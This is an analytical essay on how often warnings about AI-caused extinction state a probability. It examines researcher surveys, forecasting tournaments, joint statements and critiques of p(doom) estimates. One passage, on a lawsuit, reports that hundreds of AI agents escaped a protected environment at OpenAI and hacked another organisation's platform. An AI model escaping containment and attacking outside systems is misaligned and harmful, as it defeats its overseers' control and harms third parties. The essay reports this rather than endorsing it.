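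Even this collection contains an entry that a strict coder would reject. AI Impacts lists Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* as giving a probability of about 1 that advanced AI kills "literally everyone", but the essay expresses near-certainty in words. The compiler converted those words into a number, so a count of the entries would include a numerical warning that Yudkowsky didn't write.

A third list, Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, groups people by whether they think outside controls on AI can work, and flags those who lead companies that build it. This is more informative than sorting the estimates by size, and the compilers warn that the estimates differ in their conditions, time horizons and definitions. But the list includes only people who have published estimates.

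### Surveys of AI researchers

The tally also leaves out surveys, because respondents have to give a number and so have not chosen one over words. Many of them are also not worried about extinction. Researchers solicited the forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in the same way. But most of the figures that other people borrow come from surveys, so it is important to know what the questions were.

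AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and 738 replied (a 17% response rate). For the next round, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports, it wrote to around 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied (15%).

Both surveys asked about catastrophe in more than one way. The "long-run outcome" question had the same form as Müller and Bostrom's, but respondents had to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The worst of the five outcomes was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other questions asked directly for the probability of extinction or comparable disempowerment, and each respondent saw only one of these.

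| Question | 2022: answers | Median | Mean | 2023: answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, caused by future AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | – | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

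The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the second question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. A writer can accurately cite 5%, 9%, 10%, 14%, 16% or 19% as the 2023 survey's figure.

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the third question should get a lower answer than the second, but it got a higher one both times. In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that this might be noise, since different people answered each question, or that a more specific story sounds more plausible. In 2023, with larger samples, the gap between the means was 3.2 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.2. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys, so noise became a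 much weaker explanation, and the wording appears to affect the answers.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a related experiment in which wording mattered far more. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and their estimates may be steadier, but the 5% still shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

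Critics have also questioned the framing and the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to asking researchers for a probability of extinction in this way. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered the main complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. People who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that the 5% wasn't produced by people already committed to worrying about AI. It doesn't show whether the wording affected the answers, since all respondents read much the same questions.

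Who is asked can change the answer even more. At a public event at Harvard, researchers put an adapted version of the second question to the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% before the event, about three times the mean among AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject. They also gave ranges instead of exact figures, and answered more than two years after the AI researchers.

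Some surveys on the subject produce no probability. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with a background in AI and got 111 responses (about 10%), two-thirds of them from academics. The survey asked how strongly respondents agreed with nine statements but did not ask for their p(doom). It found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements (77 + 43 − 100). Someone could reasonably hold both views with a p(doom) of either 0.1% or 10%.

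A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% named existential risk, fewer than named misinformation or jobs, and concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. This is consistent with the AI Impacts surveys, in which 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A person can think extinction has a one-in-ten chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Nearly everyone gives a probability when asked for one, but few mention extinction when asked what worries them most, so a count of explicit probabilities depends heavily on the question.

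### One survey figure in many warnings

Repeated citations of one survey can raise the share of warnings that include a number, even if nobody makes a new estimate. AI Impacts keeps a list of notable places that cited its 2022 survey. Of the ten entries, five are articles or interviews in the *New York Times*, including an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others, and the rest include Vox, *The Economist*, Politico and Bloomberg. If five of the ten were prominent warnings that quoted the survey's figure, adding them to 2023–2024 would raise the share of warnings with any kind of number from 7 of 18 (39%) to 12 of 23 (52%), though all five would repeat the same result. The share with the author's own probability would fall to 6 of 23 (26%).

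People also tend to overstate the figure when they repeat it. In the 2022 survey, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The popular version is that half of AI researchers think AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. But only 559 people answered that question, so the "half" is about 270 people, or 6% of those AI Impacts contacted. The other 94% include a few hundred who gave lower answers and several thousand who didn't answer and whose views are unknown. The question also mentioned extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

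The borrowing of survey figures began before the 2022 survey. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long research report on how AI could lead to extinction, quotes the 5% median from AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016. The practice continues, and news coverage of Hubinger's post in September 2026 set his figure beside a result from 2022. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results when Grace wrote the FAQ in October 2025. If a recent warning says "experts say 5%" or "experts say 10%", the figure quite likely reflects opinions from before the release of ChatGPT or shortly after it.

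The figures may now be reaching AI systems as well. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 18% of the explanations that language models gave for their estimates referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Its author, Julian Kauk, thinks the models' answers probably echo published polls. If he is right, a warning that cited the models' 10% as fresh support would be repeating those polls indirectly.

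### Why more mentions need not mean more numbers

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the term p(doom) appears in news articles or searches, though a yearly rise might look like a sign that more warnings state probabilities. The evidence that the term has spread is anecdotal, and includes explanations of it that news organisations printed in September 2026.

Such a count would be a poor substitute anyway. One Axios article about Hubinger's post also gave the estimates of Hinton, Musk and Amodei, so a search would find four figures, of which only one was new. It would also find articles that criticise the term, Field's survey, which never asks for it, the Australian record label, and interviews in which someone declines to answer. It would miss numerical warnings that never use the term, such as Hubinger's sentence about the next decade, which states its probability in ordinary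 words. Mentions could double because journalists repeated old figures twice as often, while the share of new warnings with a number fell.

### How far the result depends on the choices behind it

Fairly small changes to the count could reverse the comparison between the last two periods. For several alternative counts, the table shows the share of warnings that state the author's own probability.

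| Change | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 18 (33%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Add the Bletchley Declaration, the call for red lines and *Pacing the Frontier* | 6 of 19 (32%) | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Leave out the five statements from 8–11 September 2026 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Leave out Coxon's 10%, which survives only as a paraphrase | 6 of 18 (33%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Leave out Hassabis, whose interviewer did not mention AI | 6 of 18 (33%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
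| Two provisional entries turn out to contain an own probability | 6 of 18 (33%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |

The last row is the most serious. Seven of the sixteen entries for 2025–2026 are provisional: Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the letter from the Royal Society's fellows, Amodei's January essay and four institutional documents. If two of the seven contained the author's own probability, the share would rise instead of fall. If all seven did, it would be 69%. The institutional documents, at least, are more likely to cite a survey result in their notes, which would change only the version that counts borrowed estimates.

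Three of the four numbers in the third row (2025–2026) come from a single week, during Coxon's resignation and the argument that followed it. Without that week, numbers would look much rarer in this period than in the one before, and a count that ended in August 2026 would have supported a much more confident claim that they were disappearing.

Counting people instead of documents also shows a decline, but of a different size. Six people issued the warnings in the 2023–2024 row, and five of them gave a number at least once. In 2025–2026, four out of seven did. Hinton made four of the ten statements in the earlier period, including a refusal and a speech without a number, so he affects the count by document more than anyone else.

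The selection of individual statements is the weakest part of the tally. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes three estimates of the probability of doom that the tally omits: Daniel Kokotajlo's 70% and Dan Hendrycks's figure of more than 80%, both from 2023, and Mostaque's 50% from 2024. Adding all three would raise the share for 2023–2024 to 9 of 21, or 43%. But numerical quotations are easier to find because people collect them. Sam Altman's "lights out for all of us", from January 2023, is just as famous and is also missing. The tally also omits *AGI Ruin*, Lila Ibrahim's "It's not zero" and Amodei's essay of September 2026. None of these four statements gives the author's own probability, and adding them would lower the share in all three periods since 2020.

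The finding that joint and institutional warnings give no probabilities of their own is more robust. Five of the sixteen texts are provisional, but in the other eleven the signatories or institution assert no probability as their own. Adding a few more letters or changing the rule about Bletchley would not eliminate the difference between these warnings and books and interviews.

Determining whether the share of warnings that state a probability differs between periods would take a much larger sample, drawn from news archives by a rule that ignores whether a text contains a number. If the true shares were 33% and 25%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 460 independent warnings from each period, and there may not be that many prominent ones.

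## Why warnings include or omit a number

People rarely explain why they left a probability out of a warning. Their statements on other occasions and the differences between venues offer some clues. The table lists five common explanations and what each one predicts.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Coalitions need wording that every member can accept | Joint texts lack numbers even when their signatories have given numbers elsewhere |
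| A vague claim is hard to prove wrong | People who avoid probabilities also avoid other risky claims |
| Numbers cause legal and commercial trouble | Companies avoid numbers, and their staff give them only as personal views |
| No number is justified | The same person declines to give a number everywhere |
| A number would anchor readers or sound absurd | Speakers give numbers to specialists and words to the public |

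Individuals may also omit a number simply because nobody asked. The individuals in the tally stated their own probability in 7 of 12 answers to questions, but in only 3 of the 9 statements they volunteered. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about a quarter of the time. The paired statements by Bengio, Hinton and Amodei also support this explanation.

### Coalitions

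The coalition explanation fits the record best. None of the nine joint warnings contains a probability, although many of their signatories have given one. Dan Hendrycks, whose center organised the 2023 statement, has given an estimate above 80%, and Amodei, who signed it, has said 25%. Estimates among experts as a whole vary more widely. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's 99% with Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero. LeCun did not sign the 2023 statement, even though it gave no number.

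Hendrycks and Amodei could both have signed a sentence saying the risk was at least 10%, but the center would have lost other signatures. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The rest could not honestly have signed. A floor of 1% would have excluded fewer people, but someone who puts the risk at 80% might have thought it made the danger sound small.

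Organisers could print each signatory's estimate even when the signatories disagree, but they never do. Perhaps they expect that a list running from 1% to 90% would distract from the message that experts are united. This is a guess, since Hendrycks didn't mention probabilities when he explained why the 2023 statement was so short.

The coalition explanation also doesn't apply to people who write alone. Altman and Amodei had no co-signatories to satisfy in their respective warnings, a 2015 blog post and a January 2026 essay.

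### Reputation, lawsuits and share sales

Someone who says AI "could" cause extinction can't be proved wrong, and someone who says 10% is almost as safe. If humanity survives the decade, that outcome favours a forecast of 1% over one of 10% by a ratio of only 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be able to check the forecast. So anyone who fears that giving a number will hurt their reputation must be worried about what happens sooner, such as a journalist asking where the number came from.

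Altman's record is consistent with this kind of caution. Neither his 2015 blog post nor his remark about "lights out for all of us" includes a probability or a deadline. Yudkowsky and Soares are a clear counterexample. They give no number in their book's main claim, but they say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. One safe superintelligence built that way would prove them wrong, but it would not disprove an estimate of 90%.

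Legal exposure better explains why company documents omit a number. Anthropic's prospectus describes existential risk only in words, and lack of space can't be the reason, because Mills reported that its risk factors run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Normal companies don't estimate the chance that their products will kill everyone. Hubinger gave his number as a personal view, and Marks spoke in a personal capacity, as we would expect if legal exposure were the reason.

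However, avoiding numbers offers limited protection. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued five AI companies in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident that July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another organisation's platform. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups also use the companies' own acknowledgments that AI could someday destroy humanity. A warning without a number can therefore become evidence too, although a percentage might make it easier to argue that a company knew how serious the danger was.

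Commercial motives are harder to test because they could lead a company either to state a number, if it would impress investors, or to omit it, if it would frighten them. Axios reported that the two popular interpretations of Hubinger's post were that it was a nightmarish communications gaffe and that Anthropic was using fear as marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion.

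Only three of the seven institutional warnings came from companies, so lawsuits and share sales cannot explain most of the omissions. Academics, mathematicians and campaign groups, who have much less to fear from shareholders, have also left numbers out of their joint statements.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the estimates

Hassabis and Ibrahim declined to give a number, while Hinton gives one despite similar doubts. Someone who withholds a number because of such doubts must also believe that an unreliable number is worse than none.

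Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the most detailed argument for that belief. The two computer scientists accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They don't object to forecasting as an academic activity, or ask forecasters to stop publishing. Their objection is to governments relying on the results, and it has five premises:

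1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast must be able to justify that forecast to reasonable people who doubt it.
2. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past frequencies, a reliable model or a proven record of good forecasts.
3. There are no past events similar enough to human extinction from AI.
4. Nobody has a reliable model of how it would happen.
5. Nobody can measure how good a forecaster is at predicting it.

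They conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates.

The first premise matters because restrictions have downsides. If a government bans companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, people who would have benefited from the models can reasonably ask why.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum of how easily past frequencies can be used to estimate a probability. Coin tosses are at the easiest end. Car insurance comes next, since insurers' estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which past drivers they use. Political events are more difficult, but Philip Tetlock argued that forecasters could have compared a Greek exit from the euro with other failed negotiations or other withdrawals from international agreements. People have suggested comparing extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that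 killed many people. None of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or to lose control of it.

A good model can make up for missing records. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help scientists calculate how big an impact would darken the skies and destroy agriculture. There is no equivalent for AI, where the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments and companies behave. Some researchers estimate how much computing human-level AI would need by assuming it needs as much as a brain. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

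The remaining basis for a number is personal judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the probability of extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median estimate was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave estimates of 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds, despite financial rewards for persuading others.

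### Can forecasters prove their skill at rare events?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why it is difficult for a policymaker to choose between these groups by looking at how well they have forecast other things. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that they never go below 1%, so they report 1% even for a one-in-a-million event.

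The logarithmic scoring rule gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability they assigned to whatever happened. Under that rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts from each person to be 95% sure that the truthful one came out ahead. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion. For a floor of ε, here 0.01, the numbers grow in proportion to

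1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ (logarithmic)

1/ε⁶ = 10¹² (Brier)

The floor affects only one question in a hundred, and the forecasters' luck on the other ninety-nine drowns out the difference.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical wherever they agreed, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. A test made up only of very rare events would need far fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. By that person's own figures, the probability that none happens is

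0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If none of the 300 dangers happened, we would have good reason to think the estimates were too high. We could therefore, in principle, detect someone who overestimates rare dangers. But nobody has a list of 300 past dangers that resemble extinction from AI, so the fifth premise still holds for the estimates in dispute.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it, and among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can signal commitment. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so unsure forecasters may round up to be safe.

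They don't consider whether some estimates are too low, arguing that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for a government deciding on a ban, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high overall, because bias can also lower them. For instance, an engineer whose income depends on building AI has a reason to think the danger is small.

### Replies to the argument

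Ord argues for using numbers because vague words hide disagreement. Two officials could agree that AI is "a serious risk" and discover only when they draft a law that one meant 1% and the other 40%. They don't need to base their figures on past frequencies for this purpose, because each official only has to state what they believe.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people interpret numbers differently too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower, or 0.015%. Their example is a good objection to treating a number as self-explanatory, but it also supports Ord, because Khan's number revealed their disagreement with her about acceptable risk.

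Carlsmith gives a probability for each premise as well as the total. This meets one of Narayanan and Kapoor's demands, that forecasters explain how they reached their figures. But it doesn't supply the missing evidence for those figures, because his 40% for the difficulty of alignment is as much a judgement as an overall 5% would be.

Separate premises make part of the estimate easier to test. Carlsmith's first premise is about when people will be able to build certain systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of such milestones can be useful if the milestone is well defined. Their example of a poorly defined milestone is "human-machine intelligence parity", which forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of happening before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition too weak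 to tell policymakers much.

A third reply is that every decision implies something about the probability. Suppose a safety rule costs $100 billion and would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth, and a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. The rule breaks even if

P × 0.1 × 8 billion × $1 million = $100 billion

P = 0.000125

The threshold for action is one in 8,000. A government that accepts the other figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the probability is lower, even if no one says so. Calculating the threshold provides no evidence about the actual danger, and the result depends heavily on how the government values the loss. If it counts everyone who might ever be born, the threshold falls so close to zero that almost any precaution looks worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance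 of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the danger is negligible. One reader commented that such policies should also work if the danger is high, and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. They leave their argument for that claim to a later essay.

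The premises about past frequencies and models still hold after these replies, and the one about forecasting skill holds with a narrower justification. Together they show that nobody should treat 10% as a measurement, but not that a warning is better without a number, because a warning that extinction is "a real risk" rests on the same kind of judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagreed with the 2023 statement but called it "admirably blunt". Omitting a number avoided false precision, but the evidence for calling the risk a global priority was no firmer than Ord's evidence for saying 1 in 10.

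Doubts about the evidence probably explain why some people refuse to give a number, and may also keep people out of surveys. Scientific American reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, read the questions in the AI Impacts survey and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed an existential-risk perspective. But doubt can't explain why the same person gives a number in one place and omits it in another a few weeks later.

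### The dispute among people who worry about AI

Some people who want the public to take extinction risk seriously think numbers make that harder. The main essay in *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges readers to stop using p(doom). Its author argues that most people find explicit probabilities strange, so attaching one to an already strange claim gives them a second reason to dismiss it. Campaigners persuaded the world to worry about climate change and nuclear war without focusing the discussion on a specific probability.

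The essay recommends practising stating probabilities on harmless subjects first, such as telling a friend there is a 60% chance of going to a party. For a general audience, it advises worried people to say something like "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." The author also complains that high estimates have become a sign of group membership, which lets opponents dismiss everyone who has one as a "doomer".

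A commenter disagreed, recalling that many people had rejected earlier arguments about existential risk as mathematical blackmail. Those arguments multiplied a tiny probability by a vast number of future lives. The commenter thought people became more receptive when they heard that the probability was not tiny. The essayist agreed that mere possibility is a bad argument, but thought "bad things are likely" would reach an average person better than "bad things are 50% likely". The audience would still have to decide what "likely" means, and readers of climate reports interpreted the word inconsistently.

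*In partial defence of p(doom)*, a post whose author puts the danger at around 80%, defends asking for a number at the start of a conversation. If an employee of an AI company answers 80%, the conversation can go straight to what the employee should do about it. If the answer is under 1%, the author infers that the employee probably doesn't know the arguments. That inference is too quick, because the typical forecaster in the 2022 tournament gave less than 1% after months of hearing the arguments.

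The defence concedes that the number is of little use between people who already know the subject, and says the term p(doom) isn't worth spreading. The two posts therefore disagree mainly about newcomers. The defence predicts that a percentage will make them ask why anyone believes it, while the other post predicts that it will put them off.

Hearing other people's numbers before giving your own can also make their opinions count twice in an average. If three colleagues each say 10% and Hinton, left to himself, would say 50%, the average is 20%. If Hinton hears the others first and moves to 15%, the average falls to about 11%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the tournament's published medians to have a similar effect on later forecasters.

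There is limited evidence that people withhold numbers to avoid anchoring others or sounding absurd. None of the refusals quoted earlier mentions anchoring. Christiano put his percentages in a footnote to a public post, perhaps to avoid putting off general readers, but Hubinger and Musk gave theirs to very large audiences. Fear of ridicule could also help explain why none of the six warnings from 2014 to 2019 states the author's own probability. Krueger said that talk of extinction was taboo in the field for years, though that taboo would have discouraged warnings without numbers as well.

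### Are missing numbers a sign of threat inflation?

Some critics think these warnings exaggerate the danger, with or without numbers. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) describes the language used in 2023 and 2024 as extreme and as part of a "technopanic", an intense public reaction to a new technology. Security scholars use a related term, threat inflation, which *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009) defines as an attempt by elites to create concern that goes beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify".

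They describe four kinds of explanation for it:

- Realists think leaders who face uncertainty concentrate on the worst case because they can't rule it out.
- Psychologists point to errors of reasoning, such as interpreting ambiguous facts in line with what one already believes.
- Others look at domestic politics, where officials and interest groups may gain from public fear.
- Constructivists think a society's history and values determine what it sees as threatening.

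Only some of these involve dishonesty. Realists go further and argue that most apparent threat inflation is disagreement about the probability or significance of the worst case. If they are right, leaving out the probability hides what people disagree about.

A missing number is evidence that a warning is exaggerated only if people who exaggerate omit numbers more often than people who don't. Joint statements all omit a number, so the omission is not evidence that any particular one is exaggerated. Half of the books and individual statements lack the author's own probability. Suppose exaggerators omit a number 60% of the time and other people 45% of the time. A reader who thought a warning had a 50% chance of being exaggerated should raise that to only about 57% on finding no number.

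Warnings without numbers can also understate how much risk their signatories see. Soares, who had put the danger at over 77%, signed the statement that mentions "potential human extinction". A reader who takes "potential" to mean 20% will underestimate his concern.

A warning can also rank dangers without giving a number. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *High Anxiety* that people are entitled to some scepticism when politicians or the media claim that a danger exceeds anything in the past. Coxon's claim that no other human activity is as dangerous is open to the same scepticism.

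Adding a number doesn't prevent exaggeration. In the September article *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Shendruk (2026) called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that readers trust it because of the expert's reputation, since there is no method to trust. Shendruk also thinks the focus on extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as deepfake scams. The article itself inadvertently exaggerates a forecast. It quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, then moves the deadline up to 2030, as Chen's headline did.

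Under Thrall and Cramer's definition, judging whether a warning is inflated requires a disinterested analysis, and there isn't one that everyone accepts. Because Hubinger gave a number, we can at least compare it with the estimates from the tournament. Hubinger's minimum of 10% within ten years is more than three times the AI experts' median and 26 times the forecasters', although their figures cover most of a century. It looks inflated by that standard, but the tournament took place in 2022, before GPT-4, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

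### How audiences respond

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares numerical and verbal versions of the same AI extinction warning. In the closest work, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see little connection between extinction and their own lives.

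If they are right, the choice of subject may matter more to campaigners than whether they include a percentage. But the result doesn't show whether "over 10%" would work better than "could". The experiments on climate and intelligence reports varied the use of numbers, but they measured whether readers understood the intended probability. A reader might understand "10%" and still find the speaker less credible.

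An experiment could randomly assign people to read the same AI warning with "could", "a 1% chance" or "a 10% chance", then ask how likely they think extinction is, how much they trust the author and what they want governments to do. The answers would show whether percentages put newcomers off, as predicted in the first forum post, and whether "could" alarms readers more than "a 1% chance".
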